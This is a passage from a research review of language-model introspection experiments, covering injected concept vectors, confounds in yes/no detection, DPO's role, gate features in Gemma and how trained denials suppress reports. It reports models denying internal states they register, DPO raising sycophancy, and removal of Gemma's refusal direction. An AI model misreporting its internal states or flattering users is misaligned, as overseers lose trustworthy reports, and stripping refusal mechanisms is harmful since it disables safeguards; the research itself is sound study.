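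P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−gap)

Suppose the logit for yes minus the logit for no is −4 for "Do you detect an injected thought?" and −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", and an injection adds 5 to both gaps. The first gap becomes 1, and the probability of yes rises from 2% to 73%. The second becomes −5, and the probability stays below 1%. A researcher who counts only the answers would conclude that the model detects injections and has no general bias towards yes, even though the injection raised both gaps by the same amount.

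In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet (2025) found this pattern in Mistral Small, a post-trained model with 22 billion parameters. The injected vector was the difference between a greeting in capitals and the same greeting in ordinary type. As its strength increased, the gap rose in much the same way for the detection question and for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" At one intermediate strength, the model answered yes to the detection question and no to the arithmetic one, a result that would have passed a check like Lindsey's. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved similarly. Godet also criticised Lindsey for not publishing the control data. A reader repeated the test on Gemma 2 and found a clear separation between the questions for "sandwich" but hardly any for "water".

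Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) give the most precise version in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They tested the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 40 combinations of injection layer and strength. Without an injection, its gap on the detection question was −3.96 logits. The strongest injection at the first layer raised this gap by 3.19 and the gap on factual questions by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and their average difference was 0.01 logits.

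Hahami and colleagues also show how easily the scoring method can make this look like success. When they counted any shift towards yes from the model's initial preference for no as a detection, accuracy at that setting was 97.3%. But the shift of 3.19 was too small to cancel the initial gap of −3.96, so on average the model still favoured no.

Sridharan ran a similar comparison on 14 open models from five families. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question only 0.013 logits further towards yes than answers to the factual questions, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the average is a poor guide to any one model, because individual results ranged from +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 in one with 32 billion.

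Sridharan attributes this to injection making models less certain, which pulls large gaps towards zero, whether they are positive or negative. In support of this, injection pushed several models, though not all, towards answering no to questions such as "Is the Earth round?" But answers to "Was this a control trial?" followed no consistent pattern.

A variant trained to firmly deny inner states starts with a large negative gap. If the explanation is right, an injection would move it further towards yes than a variant that started near zero, even if neither had detected anything. This is still a prediction, because Sridharan compared questions, not variants of one base model.

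### Replies to the objection

The results from small models do not fully hold for large ones. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, both post-trained, Lindsey's 20 questions, with 15,000 injection trials per model. On questions that a model answered correctly without an injection, the rate of yes answers under injection stayed below 3%, with one exception for each model. Qwen answered yes on 22.7% of trials when asked if it had a special interest in fruits, which may be related to its tendency to guess "apple", and Llama answered yes on 11.2% when asked if snakes have eyelids. The logits also moved differently from those in Llama 3.1 8B. In the larger models, injection mostly shifted them toward no on the unrelated questions, but toward yes on the detection question.

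Questions closer to the detection prompt gave less reassuring results. Lederman and Mahowald kept the announcement that half the trials would be controls and changed only what the model was asked to detect. At one of the better settings for detection, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it could feel it had hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. When they asked whether another model had received an injection, the yes rate at many layers was as high as for the original question.

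At some layers, the original question still got more yes answers than any of these alternatives, and Lederman and Mahowald base their case for introspection on those layers. But the format of the prompt can evidently produce a sizeable part of the detection rate. None of Lindsey's 20 questions has that format, so his check could not have revealed such an effect in Claude.

Vogel, who ran similar experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, objects that Godet and Sridharan left the injection on while the model answered. Vogel injects the concept vector only while the model processes an earlier part of the conversation, so the vector cannot directly distort the answer. With this setup, the model's answers to control questions barely changed, except at extreme injection strengths.

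Vogel also gave the model false information about where the injection was. With the false information, the initial probability of yes was 3% instead of 0.8%, but the injection shifted the logits only half as much. Vogel takes this as evidence against mere confusion. Sridharan's explanation weakens that argument, because it predicts a smaller shift when the logit gap between yes and no starts closer to zero. But it explains only part of the difference. The two probabilities correspond to gaps of about −3.5 and −4.8, so a proportional pull towards zero would make the first shift about 72% of the second, rather than the observed half.

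*Latent Introspection* (2026), by Vogel and three colleagues, offers a stronger reply. It tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, Qwen's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false positive rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the prompt had merely lowered Qwen's threshold for saying yes, the bell-curve model would require a starting false positive rate below one in a million. It seems more likely that the prompt made Qwen's answers more sensitive.

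### Asking where the injection is

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask the model where a concept was injected rather than whether one was. In *Introspection via localization* (2025), Godet shows the model five numbered sentences and injects a concept into the activations over one of them. The answer is prefilled up to "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only has to supply the number. Each sentence is the target equally often, so a model that always picks the first one is right 20% of the time.

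The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B reached 98% accuracy when the injection was in layer 18 of 62, though that figure rests on only 50 predictions. Even models with around a billion parameters did better than chance. Godet had been sceptical about introspection in small models but changed position after this result. Godet suggests that the hard part of Lindsey's test may be getting the model to say it has detected something.

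Hahami and colleagues provide the best support for that suggestion, because they gave both kinds of test to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its yes-or-no answers showed no sign of detection beyond the general shift. Yet it could pick out which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88% accuracy, against 10% by chance. When two sentences received injections of different strengths, it identified the stronger one up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. It could do both only when the injections were in early layers.

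Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) call the yes-or-no test "fundamentally confounded" in small models, although the correlation they cite comes from Llama 3.1 8B alone. They ran the two alternative tasks on six Llama and Gemma models, and every model with more than a billion parameters scored above chance. They compared model sizes and families, so their results do not show what post-training contributes.

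These tasks keep a model's readiness to say yes from affecting its score, but they don't show what the model is noticing. When Godet asked which sentence the model preferred, it chose the one affected by the injection no more often than chance. But a reader found that Qwen 2.5 14B picked out the affected sentence at least as well when asked which sentence was the most abstract as when asked about an injected thought. The injection may simply make a sentence seem odd, and the model may then pick the odd one out.

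### A model that always says no

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) shows how much a yes-or-no answer can leave out. Ferrara gave eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, benchmark questions in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. On some runs, Ferrara altered part of the model's computation, for instance by scaling or replacing activations in the residual stream. The model then had to say whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. Control runs used the same questions without the alteration.

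None of the models could reliably tell altered runs from control runs. Most of the data comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 11,216 pairs of altered and control runs. Their combined d′ was 0.004, and their area under the curve (AUROC) was 0.5007, where 0.5 is pure guessing. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen control run, with ties counting half. Even this tiny advantage depended on how unreadable answers were scored. Ferrara had dropped pairs with an answer that the software could not read, and treating those answers as reporting nothing changed d′ to −0.12.

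Qwen answered no on every run, and a constant answer always gives an area under the ROC curve of exactly 0.5, whatever happens inside the network. But Qwen was less confident in that answer when Ferrara had altered the computation, and its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an area of 0.647. On the bell-curve model, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. Some information about the change was therefore reaching the output, but not enough to change the answer on any run.

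The activations contained much more information about whether a run had been altered. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the models' activations to distinguish altered runs from control runs. The probe was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral at the altered layer, and it made no errors on either model at certain later layers.

Ferrara then fine-tuned Qwen, which had always answered no, on just 800 examples, half of them with an alteration and half without. The new variant answered correctly on all 200 test runs, half of which used alterations absent from its training. Its reported d′ was 5.15, the result of counting 100% as 99.5% and 0% as 0.5% to avoid infinities.

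Ferrara concludes that untrained models fail somewhere between the internal state and the report. This does not contradict Lindsey's findings in Claude, because the alterations were not concept vectors and the models were small. The probe shows that an outside program could read the change from the activations, but not that Qwen had detected it before fine-tuning. Qwen may have had no mechanism that used this information until the extra training created one.

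## Which stage of training makes models tell injections from control trials

Ferrara got Qwen to report changes in its computation by training it on that task. Ordinary post-training doesn't include this task, yet post-trained models such as Opus 4.1 and Gemma 3 27B report some injected concepts, while their base models seem unable to. Something in ordinary post-training must produce this ability unintentionally. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is the most thorough attempt to identify it. Macar and colleagues ran the injection test on open models at several points in their training, then retrained one of them in different ways to see which part of training mattered.

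### Before and after post-training

The base version of Gemma 3 27B has no chat format, so the researchers gave it the test as a plain transcript with the speakers labelled "User" and "Assistant". It claimed to detect an injected thought on 42.3% of control trials, and on 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with an injection at layer 37 at strengths up to 4. On the bell-curve model, these rates give a d′ between −0.07 and −0.02, so the injection made practically no difference to its answers. The post-trained version never claimed to detect a thought on control trials, and it detected about 38% of injections at the same layer at strength 4.

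This comparison covers everything Google did to Gemma after pretraining. To separate the stages, Macar and colleagues used Olmo 3.1 32B, whose developers released the base model and a checkpoint after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They tested all four with Lindsey's 50 original concepts.

The base model and the SFT checkpoint both often said yes on control trials. At layer 25 and strength 4, the SFT checkpoint's detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false positive rate. After DPO, the false positive rate fell to about zero, and the detection rate was 9.8 points higher. Reinforcement learning came later, so it cannot have produced the change.

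A gap of 9.8 points is modest. The DPO checkpoint still missed about nine injections in ten, and it both reported the injection and named the right concept on only 3.5% of trials. Comparing checkpoints shows when a change happened but not what caused it, because the DPO stage differs from the SFT stage in both its data and its loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), and it starts from a model that has already been through SFT.

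### What makes DPO contrastive

DPO pushes up the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If we call this difference m, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The constant β sets how quickly the loss levels off as m grows. Macar and colleagues mostly used 0.1. At the start of training, the model and its frozen reference copy are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to about 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.626. Any other change that raises m by the same amount has the same effect on the loss, whether it quadruples the probability of the preferred response alone or makes both responses less likely.

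SFT has a simpler loss, −log π(response), which falls whenever the example response becomes more likely. It therefore reinforces everything in the example, including whatever any reasonable answer to that prompt would contain. With DPO, the features that both responses share push the loss in opposite directions and largely cancel out, so training mainly reinforces what sets the better response apart from the worse one. "Contrastive" here means that the training signal comes from this comparison.

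When training Olmo with DPO, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately pair good responses with much worse ones, on the principle that the gap between two responses matters more than the quality of either. They present DPO as a way to gain capabilities that SFT alone cannot provide, though they probably weren't thinking of the ability to notice injected thoughts.

### Retraining one checkpoint in different ways

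Macar and colleagues trained the Olmo SFT checkpoint for one pass over 5,000 random pairs from the public DPO data, under various conditions. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows the results at layer 25 and strength 4. The last two rows show the official checkpoints for comparison.

| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate (points) | Introspection rate |
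|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| SFT on the rejected responses | −16.2 | 4.6% |
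| DPO with reversed pairs | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5% |

Standard DPO on 5,000 preference pairs, about 2% of the number used to train Olmo 3 Instruct with DPO, was enough to reproduce and even exceed the effect. SFT on the preferred responses from the same pairs did not reproduce it, so seeing good responses cannot be the cause. The reference model, which keeps the trained model from drifting too far, does not seem essential either. DPO worked nearly as well without it, and adding a similar restraint to SFT did not help.

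The shuffled pairs provide the cleanest control. For each pair, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses with a probability of one half. The texts and the loss were the same as in standard DPO, so the swaps removed only the information about which response was better. Discrimination disappeared (+0.6 points, with an error of 2.8). Training on consistently reversed preferences gave the lowest score.

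Ranking the models by introspection rate, which counts only correct identifications on injection trials, would have put a variant trained with SFT on the preferred responses above the official DPO checkpoint. The SFT variant said yes and named the right concept on 4.6% of injection trials, more often than the DPO checkpoint did. But it also said yes so often on control trials that its reports couldn't be used to tell the two kinds of trial apart, whereas the DPO checkpoint's could.

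DPO does not always work, however. The gap was only 5.8 points with β at 0.01, and it vanished at 0.5. Macar and colleagues also applied DPO to the Gemma base model, using the same Olmo data. The best of three settings gave a gap of +4.6 points and the worst −4.9, compared with −2.7 for the untouched base model and +38.2 for Google's post-trained version. The best DPO run therefore made up less than a fifth of the difference between Google's two models. The researchers suspect that Google's recipe includes stages or data they could not replicate, but what produces most of Gemma's discrimination is unknown.

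Supervised training can also teach detection. Ferrara's fine-tuned Qwen answered correctly on every test run, and Hahami and colleagues trained small models to locate injections much better. Both studies trained models on the task itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets fine-tuned models aside because such training may install a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity. DPO's effect is surprising because its training pairs never show an injection.

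### Scores below zero

A negative score means that a model says yes less often on injection trials than on control trials, so its answers depend on the injection, but in the wrong direction. The SFT checkpoint's answers therefore do depend on injections, even though its reports are useless. Reversing every answer from the variant trained on reversed pairs would give it the best score in the table.

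The grading may partly explain the SFT checkpoint's low score. Macar and colleagues' grader counts garbled answers as a no, and injections garble some answers. Suppose a variant says yes on 60% of control trials, and an injection garbles a fifth of its answers but changes nothing else. Its detection rate will be 48%, which is 12 points below its rate on control trials, so its score will be −12. Under the same assumptions, a variant that always says no on control trials will score 0. Garbling therefore lowers the scores of variants that often say yes, and the SFT checkpoint may tell injections from control trials better than its score suggests. But garbling cannot explain the positive scores after DPO, because it never turns a no into a yes.

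Sridharan hypothesizes in *Introspection or entropy?* that injections weaken strong preferences for either answer, which could explain both signs. Injections would hardly change the answers of a model near the middle, such as the Gemma base model at 42.3%. DPO would then produce "discrimination" merely by making "no" the default answer, which any disturbance could weaken.

Uncertainty cannot fully explain Gemma's results, because it can raise the probability of yes only to one half, and Gemma detects some concepts far more often than that. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at the same strength setting, 100 times each. The post-trained Gemma detected 55 of them on at least 90% of trials (garlic on all 100) and never detected 63, including silk. The size of the vectors does not explain the difference, since larger ones were, if anything, slightly harder to detect. Olmo's average detection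 rate is too low to support the same argument, so Sridharan's explanation remains more plausible for that model.

### Why the subject of the training data matters so little

The ability might come from preference pairs in which an assistant talks about itself. Such pairs could, for example, teach a model to deny having thoughts, and so stop it from claiming imaginary ones. To test this, Macar and colleagues sorted Olmo's preference data into eight domains, including safety, mathematics, code, science and multilingual text. They trained with one domain left out at a time, then on each domain alone.

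No single domain of preference pairs was necessary for the effect. Removing any one domain left the score between +8.3 and +14.2 points, and the score was lowest without the multilingual pairs. Multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9, as much as the whole mixture, and mathematics pairs alone gave +7.8. Safety pairs alone gave the least, +3.8 with an error of 2.7, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on explicit lessons about AI minds, and must come from something the mathematics and multilingual pairs have in common.

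DPO can also change other dispositions that its training data does not obviously address. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 7B became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after the DPO stage. Training only on the pairs that Olmo's developers had built to differ widely in quality increased sycophancy more than training only on pairs chosen by a GPT judge.

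Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) give a clue about the relevant disposition in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They tested the same Olmo 3.1 stages, but made meaningless changes to the activations over a sentence, either adding random noise or setting some of the numbers to zero (dropout). They then asked the model whether a perturbation had been applied and, as controls, asked questions it had no way of answering, such as whether a coin tossed earlier had landed on heads. After DPO and reinforcement learning, the model answered "no" more often to all the questions without a clear answer, not just the one about perturbations.

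This result counts against Fornasiere and colleagues' suspicion that post-training trains the model specifically to deny perturbations. DPO apparently makes Olmo less likely to affirm anything it has no grounds for. That would explain how preference pairs on almost any subject could reduce false positives to zero, since the worse response in a pair may well assert things without grounds, whatever the subject. This last step is a guess, and even if it is right, it explains only the drop in false positives, because a model that had only become less likely to affirm things would also answer no on injection trials.

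### How an injection switches off the default no

The other half requires looking inside the network. Macar and colleagues did this with the post-trained Gemma because Google DeepMind researchers had released the tools for it. In each layer of such a model, attention moves information between token positions, and then a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

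During an injection, the researchers replaced the output of one part of the model at a time with its average output from runs without an injection. Replacing attention in any one layer hardly changed the detection rate. Replacing the MLP at layer 45, eight layers after the injection, reduced it from 39.0% to 24.2%, more than replacing any other part. The researchers also copied each part's output from an injection run into a run without one, and only this MLP's output noticeably increased the number of yes answers.

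To see what the MLPs were doing, the team used transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained model that imitates an MLP but breaks its output into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

Macar and colleagues ranked the features in the layers after the injection by how strongly they favoured "No" over "Yes", and called the top 200 gate features. The strongest, in layer 45, is active in ordinary text just before an emphatic no, as in "a resounding NO". It is also highly active when the model is asked the detection question without an injection. Its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, and adding the reversed vector lowers it too, so a plot of activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

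In the main experiment, the researchers injected a concept but set the gate features back to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They call this ablation, although it restores the gates' activity instead of removing it. When they gave the gates their injection values in a run without an injection, Gemma claimed an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. By contrast, the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had no measurable effect. An injection seems to work mainly by suppressing what makes Gemma answer "No", and hardly at all by adding support for "Yes".

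Restoring the gates had less effect on naming the concept. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer for Gemma, it still named the right concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before the gates were restored. Detection and identification evidently use largely different parts of the network, which fits the dissociation that Lederman and Mahowald found in models' answers.

Macar and colleagues traced the drop in gate activity to features they call evidence carriers, which become more active as an injection gets stronger in some particular direction. There are hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Some match the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts and, when there is no injection, are active around interjections and changes of tone in informal writing.

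No small group of carriers is essential. The researchers had to reset 441,000 of them to reduce detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, whereas resetting fewer than 200 gates had a slightly larger effect. But the carriers do suppress the gates. Resetting all the carriers upstream of the strongest gate roughly doubled its activity during an injection. This was true even for "monuments", which Gemma never detected, so the carriers suppress the gate for that concept too, but not enough for Gemma to detect it.

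The injected vector activates many carriers, each of which provides a little evidence that something is abnormal. Together, the carriers weaken a much smaller set of gates. Once the gates are weak enough, the model no longer answers no by default and can report the injection.

This arrangement can also respond to injections in opposite directions. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detects and injected the difference between each pair's vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. If only a single direction mattered, at most one of the two injections should produce a "yes". Both did for 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts that Gemma usually misses.

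The gates look like ordinary mechanisms for giving negative answers to questions. Lindsey had suggested that the most mundane explanation of the results in Claude was a collection of narrow circuits, some of which might reuse mechanisms unrelated to introspection. The Gemma circuit fits that description well.

### The same gates in the base model

The upside-down V of the strongest gate is much weaker in the base version of Gemma than in the post-trained one. The same is true of two other leading gates. The pattern remains after removing the refusal direction, so it does not depend on the mechanism behind refusals. Macar and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training develops the gates rather than just bringing out a mechanism that was already there.

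The researchers used transcoders trained on the post-trained model for both models so that they could compare the same features. This weakens the comparison, because the transcoders could easily miss a similar mechanism in the base model if it used somewhat different directions.

Replacing whole MLP outputs does not require transcoders, and replacing them at any single layer made no difference in the base model. But this is limited evidence, because the base model says yes about as often with an injection as without one, so there was no detection for the replacement to reduce. Both findings are what we would expect if the circuit is missing, but we would expect similar results if the base model had the evidence and did not use it to answer.

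### Other formats and other characters

The detection ability is strongest when the model answers as the assistant. Macar and colleagues gave the post-trained Gemma the same injections in six dialogue formats:

- the standard chat format
- the same conversation as plain text, without the special markers of the chat format
- reversed roles, with the user being asked about injected thoughts
- plain text with no roles at all
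- a dialogue between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob
- a request to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state

Gemma detected fewer injections with plain text, reversed roles or no roles than in the chat format, but it still detected a significant number and had no false positives. In the last two formats, where Gemma wrote for a character, it also reported injected thoughts on control trials, seemingly because it wrote what suited the story.

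The paper's abstract mentions 0% false positives across diverse dialogue formats, which overstates the results for Alice and Bob and for the story. Even in the standard format, the 0% figure comes only from trials numbered 1 to 10. When the researchers tried other numbers, some led Gemma to make things up, and "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples.

Gemma and the larger Qwen3-235B still had moderate detection rates and no false positives with two reworded versions of the prompt. One let them talk about any concept they liked if they detected nothing, and the other gave the share of trials with an injection as only 20%. When the models were just asked whether they noticed anything unusual, with no mention of injections, both detected fewer injections and had more false positives.

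The base model received its questions as plain text, but the missing chat markers alone cannot explain its failure, because the post-trained model could still tell injections from control trials in plain text. However, the post-trained model carries its assistant character over into plain text, whereas the base model may treat every transcript much as Gemma treated the dialogue between Alice and Bob. The base model's 42.3% false positive rate is consistent with this.

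A fairer test might first show the base model several completed trials, with correct answers of both kinds, so that it could infer from the examples that yes is correct only when there was an injection. If it still could not tell injections from control trials, the case that it lacks the ability would be much stronger. The same caution applies to the Claude base models, none of which had a net score above zero.

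### Did post-training create the ability?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* has described this result slightly differently over time. An early workshop abstract described introspection as "largely elicited by post-training", which suggests that the ability existed before post-training. The later conference abstract says that it "emerges specifically from post-training". The full paper leans towards the view that post-training creates the ability, because of the gates, but acknowledges that its experiments did not identify how post-training brings about the change.

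The answer may depend on which part of the ability we mean. To report an injection, a model needs a usable trace of it in its activations and a way for that trace to change its answer to a yes-or-no question. There is now good evidence that base models have the trace.

Fornasiere and colleagues also showed the Olmo 3.1 checkpoints two sentences, disturbed one with noise, and asked which it was. The base model was already above chance, and every later checkpoint was right more than 95% of the time. That includes the SFT checkpoint, whose answers about injected thoughts were worse than chance. But when asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, the base model answered at chance.

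Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, obtained an even clearer result for the closely related Olmo 3 32B. They showed the base model nine numbered sentences in plain text, added a vector to the activations over one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. Half the vectors stood for concepts and half were random. The base model picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. It had no post-training, although the last part of Olmo's base training includes some instruction data.

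That figure comes from the most favourable setting, in which a vector four times as long as a typical activation was added after the first layer. When Rubin and colleagues added an equally strong vector at layer 6, accuracy dropped to 37.7%. An injection that early is probably much like altering the words themselves, so the model may only need to spot which sentence is different. Macar and colleagues injected Olmo at layer 25, where the same model might do much worse. Rubin and colleagues note that they did not test whether yes-or-no detection appears with DPO.

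They also followed the model through pretraining. After 8.4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the total, a linear probe on the activations could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Even with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The trace of the alteration therefore needs little training, since the architecture alone carries some of it forward. The model learns to use the trace in its answers much later, but for choosing between sentences it does so without post-training.

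So base models have some access to changes in their activations, but in tests so far they have not turned this access into reliable yes-or-no reports. In the LessWrong discussion of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, one reader proposed that preference training adds a sparse pathway on top of representations the model already has. The reader compared this with refusals, where probes can find sensitive content in base models that do not yet refuse to discuss it. This proposal is probably the best summary of the evidence. Post-training would supply a default answer of no and a connection that lets an existing signal override it. Training transcoders on both base and post-trained models and comparing their evidence carriers would test this more directly.

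DPO's role is less certain than that of post-training as a whole, because the stage-by-stage evidence comes from one model family, Olmo, where DPO always follows SFT and precedes reinforcement learning. The retraining experiments show that DPO without SFT can enable models to tell injections from control trials, but none of them replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning might have the same effect, since it also favours better responses over worse ones.

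Testing other models could help settle this. Tülu 3 has the same three stages as Olmo, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an earlier Olmo generation whose developers also compared its Instruct models stage by stage. If Apertus 1.5 began to tell injections from control trials after reinforcement learning but before DPO, or if Olmo's RL-Zero models did so with no DPO stage, then DPO would be only one of several ways to produce this ability.

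## How trained denials hide detection, and what brings it out

Post-training may help a model detect injected thoughts and also discourage it from reporting them. Many post-trained models answer questions about their inner lives with a stock denial, such as "As an LLM, I don't have feelings". These models may also deny an injected thought that their network has registered. In Lindsey's "ocean" example, Claude denied having an injected thought and then immediately mentioned a calm ocean, as we would expect if this happens.

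Researchers can test this idea by weakening the denials and comparing the model's answers on injection and control trials. If injections leave the model nothing to report, it should say yes more often on both. If the denials were hiding real detections, the extra yes answers should come mainly on injection trials.

Even then, the change might have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Removing refusals is unlikely to teach a model to detect injections, because it gives the model no practice at detecting them, but training on hundreds of labelled injections can.

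### Gemma without its refusal direction

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues tested the idea on the post-trained Gemma 3 27B. They removed the model's refusal direction, which helps it turn down harmful requests, because they suspected that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. They injected concepts at layer 37 and used strength 2 instead of the usual 4 because the edited model became less coherent at higher strengths.

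| | Original Gemma | Without refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Introspection rate | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False positive rate | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The edit raised detection on injection trials by 53 points and false positives by about 7. Macar and colleagues conclude that refusal mechanisms suppress both true detection and false positives.

The edited model named the right concept for 38% of the injections it reported, nearly as often as the original (43%). This is weaker evidence of real detection than it seems, because Gemma often named the right concept even when the researchers wrote the "yes" for it. A model that said yes for some unrelated reason would therefore often have named the right concept too.

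The edit seems to leave the detection mechanism in place, since detection in the edited model still depends most on the MLP at layer 45. However, some of the features that carry evidence to the gates are less closely related to detection than before, and Macar and colleagues suggest that the edit may have opened other routes for this evidence. Counteracting refusal also does not fully explain which concepts Gemma detects, because the main axis separating detected from missed concepts is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

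### How much of the rise could be a lower threshold

Both rates went up, as they do when a model needs less evidence before it says yes. The sensitivity measure d′ can show how much of the rise this might explain. Macar and colleagues do not make this calculation. For the edited model,

d′ = z(63.8%) − z(7.3%) = 0.35 + 1.45 ≈ 1.8

For the original model, z(10.8%) is −1.24, but d′ has no finite value when the observed false positive rate is zero. The comparison therefore depends on the original model's underlying false positive rate, which is presumably a little above zero.

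| Assumed true false positive rate of original Gemma | Its d′ | What the edit did to sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | Raised it |
| 0.12% | 1.8 | Left it unchanged |
| 0.01% | 2.5 | Lowered it |

If the original model would falsely report a thought about once in 850 control trials, it is exactly as sensitive as the edited model, and the whole rise comes from a lower threshold.

Ruling this out would take many control trials. A model with a true rate of 0.12% would have a clean record 89% of the time in 100 trials and 31% of the time in 1,000. Excluding that rate at the usual 5% level would take about 2,600 clean trials. Macar and colleagues describe 100 injection trials per concept, ten for each trial number from 1 to 10, but they don't give the number of control trials there. Running more control trials would also help less than it seems, because without an injection the prompts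 differ only in the trial number. There are just ten distinct control prompts, and repeating one only samples the model's answer to it again.

The calculation also assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. Gemma detects some concepts almost always and others never, so the curve for injection trials is probably wider. If it were 1.5 times as wide, a change of threshold alone would explain the results only if the original model's false positive rate were about 0.006%, which is too low to distinguish from zero with any realistic number of control trials.

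All of this is consistent with the denial hypothesis. A model that detects injections but tends to deny them has a high threshold for reporting them, and removing that tendency should lower the threshold. But the 53 points would then measure how strongly Gemma had tended to deny injections, and the edited model would be no better than the original at telling injections from control trials.

Macar and colleagues repeated the edit on Ministral 8B, Yi-1.5 9B, Qwen2.5 14B and Olmo 3.1 32B. This time they compared the logits for "Yes" and "No" instead of grading whole answers, so a disclaimer about having no thoughts could not count as a failure. They also remeasured Gemma this way. At each model's best setting, the edit increased the gap between detection and false positive rates, by 14.6 points in Olmo and 58.2 in Gemma. At strength 2, the average gain was 32.9 points in Gemma and negligible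 in Olmo. The same edit with a random direction did not help at most settings, so general damage to the network probably does not explain the gains.

The figures for the best settings warrant caution because each setting had only ten control trials. A model with a false positive rate of 25% would still produce no false positives in about 6% of ten-trial sets, and choosing the best of many settings favours those with lucky results.

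### Training models to affirm inner states

The refusal direction may do more than produce denials, so Macar and colleagues also targeted the denials directly. They briefly trained the finished versions of the same five models with DPO on about 1,000 pairs of responses. In one set of pairs, the preferred response affirmed having internal states such as emotions, and the rejected one denied having them. In another, the preferred response claimed only functional counterparts, states that play the role in the model that feelings play in a person, and the rejected one stressed how AIs differ from humans.

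Three other sets served as controls. One rewarded an emotional tone, one rewarded tentative wording, and one was made up of random pairs from Olmo's ordinary preference data.

At strength 2, training on the functional claims improved discrimination in all five models, and training on the direct claims improved it in all but Ministral. The gains were largest in Gemma and Qwen and smallest in Olmo, and false positives stayed near zero. The emotional tone also raised detection but sharply increased false positives, and tentative wording had no effect. The claims a model learned to make about itself evidently mattered more than whether it sounded emotional or unsure. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not reproduce the gains and often made models report thoughts indiscriminately.

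This is probably the best evidence for the denial hypothesis. The training changed what the models would claim about themselves but gave them no practice with injections, so it more likely revealed an existing ability than created one. The threshold problem still applies, though. With a d′ of 1.8, a model can detect 30% of injections at a false positive rate of 1%, so a lower threshold could raise detection considerably while false positives stayed near zero.

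### Edited models and helpful-only models

Gemma without its refusal direction and Anthropic's helpful-only models both refuse less than their production versions. But Gemma was edited after it had gone through all of Google's post-training, whereas Anthropic's helpful-only models, by Lindsey's account, had different post-training from the start. Comparing Gemma before and after the edit therefore shows the effect of a single change, though the edit may affect more than refusals. A comparison between the two versions of a Claude model shows the combined effect of many training differences.

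The edited Gemma makes false reports on only 7.3% of control trials, possibly because it still has the gates that post-training developed. A helpful-only model may never have developed such a strong default "No", because its training rewarded different things. That could explain why the helpful-only Opus 4 reported imaginary thoughts, but confirming it would require looking for similar gates in both versions.

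Anthropic could separate these effects by removing the refusal direction from the production Opus 4 and comparing the edited model with the helpful-only version. If the edited model also began to report concepts such as umbrellas and carousels on control trials, the lack of refusals would be enough to explain those reports. If it did not, the cause would probably be something else in the helpful-only training, perhaps the weaker emphasis on honesty.

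### A signal that fades before the answer

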